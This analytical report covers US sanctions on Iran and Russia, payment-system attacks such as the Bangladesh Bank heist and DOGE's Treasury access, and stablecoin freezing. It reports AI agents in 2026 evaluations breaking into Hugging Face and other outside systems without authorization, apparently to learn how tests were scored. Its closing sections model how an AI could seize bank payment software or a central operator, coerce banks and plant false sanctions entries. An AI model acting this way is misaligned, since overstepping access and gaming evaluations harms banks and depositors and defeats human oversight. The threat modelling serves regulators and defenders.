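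Each power reached people the others missed. The sector decision of August 24 let OFAC designate a Hong Kong gold dealer or a Dubai shipping agent for working in those parts of Iran's economy, though the decision itself froze nothing. The Section 311 proposals threatened bank branches whose depositors' money the Treasury didn't want to trap. The license changes closed lawful routes, and the rewards, worth 10 to 30 percent of any penalty collected, gave employees abroad a reason to report their own companies.

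Other governments then did things that OFAC had no authority to do. According to dpa-AFX's *Iran's Economy Is In Free-fall After 100 Days Of Operation Economic Outcast*, which summarizes the Treasury's own account, Turkey took control of Golden Global and revoked the operating license of Iran's Bank Mellat, and the UAE, Oman, Iraq, Georgia and Azerbaijan barred Iranian airlines. Arab News' *100 days into the "economic pariah"* adds that Lebanon canceled Bank Saderat's license in October. It argues that such steps hurt Iran more than another designation does, because Iran can rename a ship or replace a middleman more easily than it can replace a licensed bank. These governments may have acted out of fear for their own banks' dollar accounts. Some also had grievances against Iran, which had been attacking ships in the Gulf.

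The Treasury did not act against the biggest targets. When launching Operation Economic Outcast, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened to cut off anyone who laundered money for Iran from the dollar system (Rennolds, *US Treasury Secretary launches 'Operation Economic Outcast' aimed at isolating Iran*, 2026). But he didn't say which countries could face secondary sanctions, and asked, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Critics complained that he had spared major Chinese banks. In December an official replied that there was no need to target China because Iran had no more oil to sell there.

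### What the campaign achieved

On December 2 the Treasury said that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since August 25 and that its currency had fallen more than 60 percent in less than a year, to about 3 million rials to the dollar. Trend's *Iran has not loaded crude oil onto vessels since August 25* reports that Kpler, an independent firm that tracks cargoes, also found no crude loadings after that date. According to official Iranian figures, consumer prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier.

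The sanctions probably didn't stop the oil. Designations work through buyers, insurers and banks, usually over weeks, but the loadings stopped a day after the launch. A navy can stop ships that quickly, but the blockade had begun in April, so it can't explain the date by itself unless the navy changed its enforcement.

What the sanctions themselves added is easier to see in what happened to the money. Arab News describes a division of labor in which the navy intercepts the cargo and the Treasury pursues the broker who sells it and the bank that moves the payment. Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* (2026) reports that in November the Treasury said Iran was trying to recover billions of dollars from its brokers, many of whom had kept the proceeds. The Treasury has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a seller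 that can't use an ordinary bank or sue in a foreign court has to trust middlemen who know it has no other choice.

None of this had produced a peace agreement by early December. According to Arab News, Matthew Levitt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy told the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat that he expected Iran to cut its support for allied armed groups in the coming weeks and months. Barak Barfi of New America, another research institute, was more cautious and thought Iranian civilians were suffering because the government had diverted its shrinking resources to the war. Both may be right, in which case ordinary Iranians suffer before the armed groups lose support.

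### How Iranian money still moves

Suppose an Iranian factory owes $2 million to a machinery supplier in Shenzhen. It pays rials to an exchange house in Tehran. The exchange house controls a trading company in Dubai that holds dollars from an earlier sale of Iranian petrochemicals, and tells it to pay the supplier. No money leaves Iran. If the payment passes through New York, the bank there sees a Dubai trader buying Chinese machinery.

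Iran does this on a large scale. Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks* (2026), which reproduces a Treasury statement, describes dozens of exchange houses and bank affiliates that use thousands of front companies, mainly in Dubai and Hong Kong. One Dubai company designated in November, Recaz Star General Trading, had exchanged more than $170 million with people connected to one exchange house.

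FinCEN has estimated that about $9 billion in suspected Iranian shadow banking passed through US correspondent accounts in 2024. After decades of embargo, this is a serious failure of the chokepoint. But FinCEN could make the estimate only because the hub lets it see the payments, so the panopticon was working, if late. The figure is rough, because suspicion can fall on innocent companies and FinCEN can't count what no bank noticed. Such payments are also hard to find, because CHIPS settles more than 200 times that $9 billion in a single day.

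Iran also has routes that avoid the dollar. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the Treasury says Iran's central bank uses bonds from a state exchange center to finance trade in Russian rubles and Chinese yuan. China has run its own clearing network for yuan payments, CIPS, since 2015. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or roughly $24 trillion. The dollar network CHIPS settles that much in about 12 business days.

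CIPS therefore doesn't replace the dollar system, and the dollar's share of currency trading has, if anything, risen. But a sanctioned country only needs one route that works for its own trade. A country that sells oil to China can spend the yuan it earns on Chinese goods. Yuan are less useful to it elsewhere, which is why Iran still goes to such trouble to get dollars.

### Russia's recovery

Russia is a harder target than Iran because its economy is much larger and other countries kept buying its oil. By January 2025 the Treasury and the State Department had designated more than 6,000 people and companies under Russia programs. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) tried to measure the effect on Russia's economy by building a stand-in from a weighted mix of Poland, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan. The mix resembled Russia's economy in the five years before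 the invasion, so its later growth suggests how Russia might have done without the war and the sanctions.

Russia's growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than the model predicted, but GAO found no statistically significant difference in 2023 or 2024. Normal growth after a bad year doesn't make up for that year's lost output, so the damage may have lasted even though it didn't get worse. Heavy military spending may also have raised output without making most Russians better off.

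The method can't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the invasion, which would have frightened off investors anyway. It also can't show how much of the effect came through dollar accounts, because the United States and its allies restricted exports and capped the price of Russian oil at the same time. GAO found that no American agency had set measurable targets for its Russia measures, and by May 2025 the State Department's economists had stopped analyzing the measures for lack of resources. So nobody in the government can tell whether 6,000 designations achieved more than 3,000 would have.

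### Position or law

The best evidence that position matters more than institutions comes from governments that had laws but no comparable hub. In 2018 European law required companies to ignore American sanctions on Iran, but many large companies left Iran anyway. Total, a French oil company, said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, and it abandoned a major Iranian gas project. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX, a company meant to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. These governments had capable officials and functioning courts, but they couldn't offer banks anything as valuable as their accounts in New York.

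Total also had American shareholders and assets to protect, so its decision reflects the size of the American market as well as the dollar network. SWIFT's decision that year is better evidence about the network, because SWIFT is a cooperative whose members depend on the dollar network.

The case that law and enforcement add to the position rests on periods when the position stayed the same. BNP Paribas moved billions of dollars through New York for sanctioned clients between 2004 and 2012, although American banks were already central and IEEPA already prohibited the payments. Foreign banks changed their habits after prosecutors and regulators began to impose very large penalties. German research by Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, which does not involve the dollar hub, also supports this case. It found that a bank's behavior depended on whether German sanctions bound it.

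Strong state control can even weaken a hub. Drezner notes that Russia has had uneven results from threatening its neighbors' gas supplies, and argues that countries are warier of joining a network that a government runs. Private companies built the main financial networks for profit, so other countries joined without expecting anyone to use them as weapons. American institutions long benefited from going unnoticed, and each new campaign reduces that advantage.

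Institutions also limit the harm that position can do. Drezner cites Rusal and the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which American measures nearly bankrupted without officials intending it. In Rusal's case, OFAC could use licenses to keep the company in business during negotiations. Without that power, the government would have had to choose between ruining a major aluminum supplier and giving up.

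These comparisons don't show how much of the power comes from position and how much from enforcement. Position explains why a bank in Istanbul fears the Treasury more than it fears Brussels, and enforcement explains why it fears the Treasury more now than it did in 2004. Neither explains why the campaign of 2026 spared China's largest banks. The United States had the hub, the statute and a Treasury that was using both at an unusual pace. But closing those banks' dollar accounts would also have hurt the American companies and banks that trade with China, and Bessent's remark about the global financial system suggests that he had taken this harm into account.

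## What access to payment systems allows without legal authority

An intruder, a dishonest employee or an AI agent might be able to operate part of the dollar payment system without the right to give orders through it. How much they could do would depend mainly on which part they could reach. The table compares four positions, from the least access to the most.

| Position | What it can see | What it can stop or delay | What it can send | What catches or reverses the interference |
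|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user who can send messages | One institution's balances, orders and confirmations | That institution's payments | Orders on that institution's accounts | Checks by the receiving bank; account statements; requests to return the money |
| A bank's payment software | The payments of all the bank's customers | Any of those payments | Orders from any customer's account | Comparison with records at other banks; manual processing |
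| Screening data | The names a bank searches for | Payments that match a false entry | Nothing, but deleting a name may let a forbidden payment through | Comparison with the official list; complaints |
| A central operator | Every payment in the system | Every payment in the system | In principle, entries in any participant's account | Participants' own records; backup systems |

### Bangladesh Bank's stolen messages

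Bangladesh's central bank keeps dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sends payment orders over SWIFT. In early February 2016 hackers broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers, posed as its staff and tried to move $951 million, according to Fortune (2016).

The hackers sent 35 orders. The New York Fed rejected them all because they lacked the names of correspondent banks. Later that day the hackers sent them again in the right format. The New York Fed rejected 30 again and carried out five, Fortune reports.

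Reuters later found that some orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and that "Jupiter" was also in the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. This coincidence triggered a sanctions filter and led staff to look more closely, which may have saved much of the money.

| What happened to the money | Orders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers tried to move it | 35 | $951 million |
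| The New York Fed refused to send it | 30 | About $850 million |
| It went to Sri Lanka and came back | 1 | $20 million |
| It reached accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million |
| Bangladesh recovered it from the Philippines by early 2019 | – | $15 million |

The $20 million payment to Sri Lanka failed because of a misspelling. Insurance Journal (2016) reports that Pan Asia Banking, which had received the money, returned it at Bangladesh Bank's request. Most of the money in the Philippines disappeared through casinos.

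Bangladesh Bank had trouble asking for help because its SWIFT system wasn't working. According to Financial Advisor, its staff sent the New York Fed four emails and a fax, and two days passed before they could send stop-payment messages over SWIFT. Wells Fargo answered those messages the same day. Bank of New York Mellon replied the next day that it couldn't find the transaction, and Citigroup didn't answer. Financial Advisor was summarizing an account by Bangladesh Bank, which was already considering a lawsuit.

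The New York Fed said SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the orders, while Bangladesh Bank accused the Fed of a "major lapse", Fortune reports. Both statements can be true, because authentication showed that the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's system but couldn't show who was using it. Within two weeks, the two banks agreed on additional checks.

The case is still open ten years later. Willkie's *National bank of Bangladesh sues to recover funds* (2019) describes the lawsuit that Bangladesh Bank filed in New York against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, the Philippine bank that received the $81 million. The Express Tribune's *Fed backs Bangladesh as cyber-heist lawsuit kicks off* reports that $15 million had been recovered and that the New York Fed agreed to provide technical assistance. In August 2026, a court in Dhaka was still waiting for the investigators' report on the theft (BSS's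 *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14* (2026)).

### Who bears the loss when a payment is final

Although Fedwire payments are final, the receiver isn't always entitled to keep the money. If the receiver refuses to send it back, the sender can go to court.

Citibank had to go to court to recover money it sent by mistake in August 2020. It meant to pay about $8 million in interest to the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders. Staff chose the wrong settings in the loan software, three people approved the transaction, and the bank sent the lenders almost $900 million of its own money. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. A trial judge let them keep it, and Citibank didn't win its appeal until September 2022.

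Theft is harder to reverse because the thief won't return the money or wait for a judge, so American law has rules for whether the bank or its customer bears the loss. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers most large transfers, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment. But the customer bears the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The loss returns to the bank if the customer proves that the thief didn't get in through the customer's own people or systems.

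A customer in Bangladesh Bank's position would struggle to prove that, since the hackers came in through its own computers. The rule encourages customers to protect their systems and banks to check orders properly. It gives a thief who moves money no legal claim to it.

### Inside a bank's payment software

An intruder in a bank's payment software could delay customers' payment orders, change payees' account numbers or create orders no customer had given. Banks look for such interference by comparing their own records with another institution's, a process called reconciliation.

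Suppose an intruder sends a $12 million Fedwire payment from a New York bank and deletes it from the bank's ledger. The ledger shows 4,000 outgoing payments worth $900 million, but the Federal Reserve's statement shows 4,001 worth $912 million. The intruder can't edit that statement, so staff who compare the two will find the extra payment, but only after the money has gone. If the intruder had instead changed the payee's account number on a genuine order before it left the bank, the totals would agree, and the bank might learn of the theft only when the real payee complained.

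Stopping payments is easier to notice. In November 2023 a ransomware attack disabled systems at the New York brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. Bloomberg reported that the brokerage had a messenger carry settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The brokerage temporarily owed Bank of New York Mellon about $9 billion, and its parent had to cover the debt. The attackers could not stop ICBC's partners from helping it.

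This kind of fallback works for a few large transactions at one firm, but no bank has enough messengers to replace CHIPS or Fedwire.

### Changing the names that banks search for

A person with access to a bank's screening data could stop payments without changing the payment software. If someone added the Brazilian steel mill's name to a New York bank's copy of the SDN List, the bank's own staff would hold the mill's money.

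Private companies have caused similar harm by mistake. *State of New York v. Trump* (Vargas, 2025), a federal judge's ruling, recounts an earlier case in which the credit reporting agency TransUnion compared a car buyer's name with OFAC's list and reported him as a potential match. TransUnion had no power to sanction anyone, but the dealer refused to sell him a car rather than find out whether the match was real.

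World-Check, a commercial database that many banks use, listed London's Finsbury Park Mosque under terrorism. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014, saying the mosque fell outside its risk appetite. Thomson Reuters, which owned the database, apologized in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages plus the mosque's legal costs. HSBC didn't attribute its decision to the database, but the mosque discovered the entry only after losing its account.

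False additions to a bank's sanctions screening data eventually produce complaints, but deletions may not. If someone removed an Iranian exchange house, neither it nor its customers would report the error. The bank could find the deletion by comparing its data with the files on OFAC's website. But many banks buy their data from the same few suppliers, so a bad update from one supplier could affect many banks before anyone made the comparison.

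### When a central operator stops

On October 20, 2014, a fault stopped the Bank of England's settlement system for about nine hours and delayed house purchases across Britain. Staff made the most important payments manually. The Bank also extended the system's hours to 8 p.m. so the remaining payments could settle that day. An independent review by Deloitte traced the fault to earlier software changes.

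Fedwire also stopped for several hours in February 2021, after what the Federal Reserve called an operational error. Neither outage canceled anyone's debts, and banks sent their delayed payments when service returned.

An attacker who stopped a central payment system could cause much more damage by also corrupting the backups or by repeating the attack during recovery. But stopping the whole system would hurt everyone who used it, including any bank whose help the attacker wanted. An intruder who wanted to block only certain people would have to avoid detection for much longer.

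### DOGE and the Treasury's payments

The clearest recent test of what access to payment systems allows involved government employees. The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes most federal payments. In fiscal year 2025 it sent nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

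An agency that wants to pay someone sends the bureau a file. The bureau checks the file and warns the agency of possible errors or fraud. One agency employee must prepare the payment and another must certify that it is legal and correct. The bureau then sends the payment through the Federal Reserve.

In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize government technology. Two members of its Treasury team got access to the bureau's systems. Thomas Krause, a software executive, could ask staff to show him data on their screens. Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for Elon Musk's companies, had his own account. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) gives preliminary findings on what Elez could do.

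| System | Purpose | Elez's access |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Automation Manager | Checks payment files and groups them for payment | Read data and a copy of the source code |
| Secure Payment System | Lets agencies create and certify payments | Read data and a copy of the source code; could also change data from January 31 to February 1 |
| Central Accounting Reporting System | Produces reports on payments | Read data without personal details |
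| Automated Standard Application for Payments | Lets recipients withdraw grants and other funds | Read a copy of the source code |

An administrator gave Elez the power to change data by mistake, after misunderstanding an access request that officials had amended several times. Staff corrected the error within a day. The inspector general found that Elez first opened that system on February 5, during a guided demonstration, so he hadn't used the extra access. Krause's access is harder to reconstruct because looking over someone's shoulder doesn't create a log under the viewer's name.

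The team also helped look for foreign aid payments that Trump's orders might cover. Staff first searched by hand for files with certain account codes, and Elez then helped automate the review. The bureau copied the files it found and sent them to the State Department. On February 7, the day after Elez resigned, the process flagged four files. The State Department found that the order didn't cover them, and the bureau paid them that day. On February 10 the process flagged another file, and the State Department asked the bureau not to pay it. According to Vargas's ruling, the team's work didn't interrupt any payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency, because the State Department had decided to review those itself.

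The software could find a payment and hold it for review, but a department responsible for foreign aid made the decision to stop it. David Lebryk, the career official who had overseen the payment systems, had reportedly objected in January that the Treasury had no legal authority to stop payments that agencies had certified. He left at the end of the month. Krause began as a consultant, and federal rules barred consultants from supervising staff or making final policy decisions. On February 13 the Treasury changed his appointment and put him in charge of overseeing the bureau, which gave him formal authority he had not had when he could only view the screens.

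### What the courts and auditors found

Nineteen states sued, saying that DOGE's access endangered their bank details. On February 21 Vargas barred the team from systems holding personal or confidential financial data. She refused to bar it from developing ways to halt payments, because the states had shown only that their data might be disclosed, and such a ban would go much further than preventing that harm.

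Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump* reports that in May 2025 the judge let more DOGE staff use the Treasury's payment systems if they completed training and vetting. The government appealed, and Democracy Docket's *State of New York* lists the appeal as ongoing. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington rejected a separate challenge in March 2026 because the unions and advocacy group suing hadn't identified a final agency action. Neither court decided how far the Treasury may go in holding up payments that agencies have approved.

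A bureau can have sound routines and still fail to apply them to someone with powerful backing. The inspector general tested the payment process and a sample of 20 users, and called the bureau's controls generally adequate. But GAO concentrated on Elez, an employee who had skipped the normal arrival procedures, and found that the bureau had fully implemented only five of 14 security controls for the DOGE team. Elez had received access without signing the security rules, and he emailed payment information to another agency without proper encryption or approval.

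The inspector general also found ordinary errors that the payment systems had missed. One agency submitted six batches of international payments twice, and the software sent nearly $300,000 in duplicates, which the agency took 38 days to recover. In two months the bureau also sent more than 560,000 payments, worth about $23 billion, with taxpayer numbers that were obviously invalid. Most of these probably went to the right people, but certified payments can apparently go out with bad data.

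### Freezing digital dollars

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. Tether and Circle issue the two largest. Their tokens move on public blockchains, but each company controls the program that records who holds its tokens.

That program includes a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer of tokens from them. The holder still has the password-like key and can see the tokens, but can't move them. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else, such as a theft victim. Tornado Cash's immutable programs had no owner with powers like these.

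AMLBot, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, counted about $3.3 billion in Tether's tokens frozen between 2023 and 2025, against about $109 million in Circle's. Tether is larger, but it also often freezes tokens at the request of police, while Circle generally waits for a legal order. When OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of its tokens at the listed addresses almost immediately. Tether didn't freeze its tokens there, saying that American authorities hadn't asked it to.

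Freezing can also be too slow. Tether needs more than one person to approve a freeze, and the first step is visible on the blockchain, so the owner of a targeted address can move the funds before the final approval. AMLBot estimated in 2025 that owners had moved about $78 million this way.

The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical ability to seize, freeze or destroy their tokens or prevent their transfer, and to do so when lawfully ordered. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. The law takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

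An intruder that gained control of an issuer's freezing function could lock honest people's tokens as effectively as the issuer could. The holders would still have a claim on the issuer, which could unlock the tokens once it regained control. Until then, a holder who needed the money to pay wages would be unable to use it, just as in a lawful freeze.

### AI in payments and screening

Banks have for years used machine learning to look for fraud. HSBC says a system it developed with Google checks about 900 million transactions a month for signs of financial crime and produces 60 percent fewer false alarms than its earlier method. SWIFT added AI to its fraud detection service in 2025. Visa and Mastercard have introduced services that let AI agents make purchases within limits the cardholder sets.

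Language models are well suited to sanctions screening because they can recognize that two differently spelled names probably refer to the same person. In 2025, Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield found that language models produced 92 percent fewer false matches and 11 percent more true ones than the best conventional name-matching method they tried. The models were far slower, though, so a bank might use them only on the names that its ordinary software flags.

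Most of these systems make recommendations or handle narrow tasks. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75 percent of financial firms used AI, but only 2 percent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates the recent spread of AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from October, says banks are competing to adopt them.

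### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed at learning how the test was scored. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that tests at Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also led to unauthorized activity against outside systems.

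These incidents show that AI agents can get into real organizations' computers without being told to, and that the people running the agents may be slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, and OpenAI didn't establish until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. Most of the $81 million stolen from Bangladesh Bank disappeared in less time.

They don't show that an AI agent could take over Fedwire or a large bank's payment software. Hugging Face isn't a payment system, and the agents could break into it without getting past a second person's approval or making their entries match another bank's ledger. Those obstacles may be harder to overcome than Hugging Face's defenses were. But the Bangladesh hackers only needed to be able to send messages as one institution, so a secure central system doesn't protect every bank connected to it.

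In October the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. This is evidence that AI can help people attack banks, but breaking into a bank's computers doesn't necessarily let an attacker send payments from it.

### What regulators fear

Regulators worry more about what the newest AI models could do to payments than about anything they have already done. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, argues that these models reduce the skill, time and money needed for complex attacks, though they can also help banks find and fix weaknesses. The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).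 The European Central Bank gave 110 banks until the end of October to prepare plans.

British regulators relied on existing rules. According to *Preparing for Mythos and Enhanced AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Maddox, Lee and Hirst, a joint statement told firms to strengthen their defenses and check their suppliers but added no new requirements.

Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. In an August letter to the G20, he told firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt many of them at once or disable technology they share, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. He also wanted them to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no working software. Manual payments and help from other banks kept ICBC's brokerage going in 2023, but other banks could help much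 less if they were under attack too.

American regulators are also asking about the AI agents that banks install themselves. According to Khaleej Times, they want to know what limits banks place on agents, whether people still make the key decisions, and how a bank would trace an agent's actions or shut it down. An agent that handles a bank's payments already has the access that the Bangladesh hackers had to steal, so these questions matter even if no outsider breaks in.

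## Which sanctions functions an AI could copy

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld distinguished legal power from physical power, which lawyers often confused. A legal power is the ability to change someone's legal position, for example by creating or canceling a debt. A physical power is the ability to carry out the acts involved, such as signing a paper. Hohfeld distinguished both from permission. A landowner who has promised a neighbor not to sell a field to a rival still has the legal power to sell it to the rival. The sale would be valid, but it would break the promise.

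Hohfeld paired each legal power with a "liability", meaning exposure to someone else changing one's legal position. One of his examples was a statute that made certain men liable for jury service. They had no duty to serve until a court summoned them, but a court could create that duty without their consent. American banks are in the same position toward OFAC. A New York bank has no duty today to stop the Brazilian mill's payments, but it will have one as soon as OFAC designates the mill.

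An intruder with access to the bank's systems can stop the same payments but can't create that duty. The intruder's acts can still have some legal effect, since a customer sometimes has to bear the loss from a forged order. But this affects only people who agreed to the security procedure, and it doesn't oblige any other bank to act.

### Ten functions

Suppose an AI can operate some payment systems but has no official position and no help from anyone who does.

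| Function | What it requires | Does operational access supply it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching flows | Access to payment records | Fully, in the systems the AI can read | The AI needs nobody's consent to read a message, but it can't make other banks report |
| Stopping a payment | Control of an account or system on the payment's route | Fully, while control lasts | The payer can try another route |
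| Freezing a balance | Control of the ledger, and a bank that won't pay by other means | Partly | The bank still owes the money and wants to pay it |
| Binding banks one does not control | Legal power over those banks | Not at all | The AI can threaten or deceive them, but they have no duty to obey |
| Closing correspondent accounts | The bank's own decision, or an order to the bank | Partly | The AI can make an account unusable, but the foreign bank can open another elsewhere |
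| Licensing | Power over the prohibition | Partly | The AI can exempt payments from its own blockade, but can't make an unlawful payment lawful |
| Fining | Power to create a debt to the state, and courts to enforce it | Partly | The AI can take money or cause losses, but the victim can sue to recover them |
| Prosecuting | Prosecutors, courts and police | Not at all | The AI can collect evidence, but can't charge or imprison anyone |
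| Forfeiting | A law or judgment that transfers ownership | Partly | The AI can move the money, but the owner keeps a claim to it |
| Protecting those who comply | Power to release people from their obligations | Not at all | A bank that obeys the AI still owes its customers what it promised them |

An AI might be better than OFAC at monitoring payments. An AI that controlled CHIPS could read every payment that passed through it, which no staff of OFAC's size could do. But many Iranian payments carry only the name of a front company in Dubai. The Treasury can order an American bank to find out who is behind the company, while the AI would have to work it out from the data or break into another system.

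Access lets an AI copy some functions only in part. The AI can produce the same immediate result as the government, but the victim keeps a legal claim. If a court orders the forfeiture of $5 million, the government can spend the money openly. If an AI moves the same $5 million to its own account, the owner can ask every bank that receives the money to return it, so the AI would have to hide where the money came from.

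### Two captured correspondents out of five

Suppose a foreign bank sends $200 million a day through each of five American correspondent banks, or $1 billion in all. An AI controls the payment software at two of them and blocks all the foreign bank's payments there, but lets other customers' payments through.

The other three banks want the extra business but need time to arrange credit and staff. Together they can send $600 million on the first day, $900 million on the second and $1.2 billion a day from the third. The foreign bank has $1 billion of new payments to make each day and can raise enough dollars at these banks to cover what they send.

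The last column shows what would happen if the government ordered all five correspondents to stop the same payments and they obeyed.

| Day | New and delayed payments due | Sent while the AI controls two correspondents | Still waiting that evening | Sent under the legal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 billion | $600 million | $400 million | $0 |
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $900 million | $500 million | $0 |
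| 3 | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $0 |
| 4 | $1.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| 5 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $0 | $0 |

On the first day the AI stops 40 percent of the payments. By the end of the fifth day the foreign bank has made all of them, even though the AI still controls both correspondent banks. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the delays cost about $144,000. A few of the delays could cost much more, for instance if a late payment put a customer in default on a loan.

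Under the legal order, $5 billion remains unpaid after five days. Opening an account at a sixth American bank wouldn't help the foreign bank, because the order would bind that bank too. Some payments might still go through another foreign bank's account, as Iranian money does. But even if 5 percent did, that would be only $50 million a day.

The three free correspondents behave differently in the two cases because they can earn more fees by helping the foreign bank when the AI blocks a competitor, but face penalties for that help when the government forbids the payments.

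The result also depends on how many banks the AI controls. If it captured three, the other two could send at most $800 million a day at their higher capacity, which would leave the foreign bank $200 million short every day until it opened another account. If it captured four, the shortfall would be $600 million a day.

An AI might be able to reach several banks through a shared AI supplier. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a failure in these services could affect many companies at once. If all five correspondents bought their AI from these three companies, at least two would share a supplier. The same model wouldn't necessarily control payments at both banks, but a shared supplier makes it less safe to assume that at least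 three correspondents would keep working.

### When the AI controls the central operator

Now suppose the AI controls the one system through which the five correspondents pay other American banks. (In reality, banks can choose between CHIPS and Fedwire.) Of the $200 million that each correspondent handles, $20 million goes to accounts on its own books and never enters that system. The AI stops the other $180 million from each correspondent and again lets everyone else's payments through.

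Switching among the five correspondents no longer helps the foreign bank, because all their payments to other banks go through the same operator. But the correspondents could get around the AI by combining payments. Suppose one of them has to make 40 of the foreign bank's payments to customers of another American bank. With regulators' permission, it could hide the foreign bank from the AI by sending one large payment in its own name and the customers' details through a separate channel. BNP Paribas once split messages in a similar way to hide its customers from American banks.

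Assume that the correspondents need two days to recognize the problem and can then send $500 million a day in total.

| Who interferes | Sent on day 1 | Sent on day 5 | Sent over five days, out of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that controls two correspondents | $600 million | $1.1 billion | $5 billion |
| An AI that controls the central operator | $100 million | $500 million | $1.7 billion |
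| The government, by an order to all five | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On the first day, the AI at the central operator does nearly as much damage as the legal order, and it acts much faster than FinCEN could under Section 311. But the order can stay in force openly for years, while the AI has to keep control of a system that its owner, the banks and the government are all trying to recover.

The AI could also warn the correspondents that any bank that helps the foreign bank will lose its own access to the central operator, much as the Treasury threatens foreign banks with secondary sanctions. At $30 per payment and the average CHIPS payment of $3.2 million, each correspondent earns less than $1,900 a day from the foreign bank. Most would surely give that up to protect the rest of their business.

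This threat could make banks obey an AI that has no legal authority. But a threatened bank can report the threat to the Federal Reserve and ask for help. Its customers can still sue it for money it owes them, and its competitors have no duty to join the boycott. The threat works only while banks believe that the AI can carry it out and that nobody will soon remove the AI.

### False designations

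An AI could reach more banks if they mistook its instructions for OFAC's. If it added a company to the data files on OFAC's website, thousands of banks might freeze the company's money within hours, including banks whose computers the AI had never entered. The company would not be under sanctions, because no official had designated it.

OFAC could announce that the entry was false. Banks could then unfreeze the money, since they would still have it. The company could sue whoever had controlled the AI, or perhaps a data supplier with careless security. Its claim against a bank would be harder to predict, because IEEPA protects banks that rely in good faith on an order, and here there would have been no order.

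Banks would believe OFAC's announcement over the data file because they know that OFAC decides who is on the list. To make the false entry last, an AI would also have to control the channels OFAC could use to contact banks.

If a false entry names a bank, OFAC may repudiate it too late to save the bank, because OFAC can't make depositors bring their money back. Suppose a small foreign bank has $5 billion in deposits and $750 million in cash, and depositors withdraw $500 million a day after the news. If OFAC corrects the list after one day and the withdrawals stop, the bank survives with $250 million in cash. If the correction takes two days, the bank runs out of cash halfway through the second.

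An AI could also weaken real sanctions, which it can't copy, by repeatedly making false entries. Banks might start calling OFAC before acting on new names, and if each check took a day, people OFAC had really designated could empty their accounts first.

### Authority borrowed from banks and rulers

Private banks have powers of their own that an AI could exploit. A correspondent bank can usually stop serving a customer, as HSBC did with the Finsbury Park Mosque, and it doesn't need a government order to do so.

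Suppose all five correspondents buy risk ratings from the same AI system, and it wrongly rates the foreign bank as a likely money launderer. Each correspondent earns about $470,000 a year in payment fees from the foreign bank. If a proper investigation costs $200,000 and a mistake could lead to a penalty of many millions, all five may close the bank's accounts. Although the AI would not have blocked any payments itself, the bank would then lose all $1 billion of its daily payments, as it would under a legal order.

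OFAC couldn't repudiate these decisions, because they were never made in its name. It could say it had no objection to the foreign bank, but the correspondents could still turn the bank away. A successful lawsuit against the rating company might produce little money, as the mosque's £10,000 in damages suggests. The foreign bank's best hope would be a sixth bank that used different information or would investigate properly for a higher fee. That possibility is the main difference from a legal order, under which no fee would make the business lawful. If every large bank used the same ratings, the difference might not help the foreign bank much.

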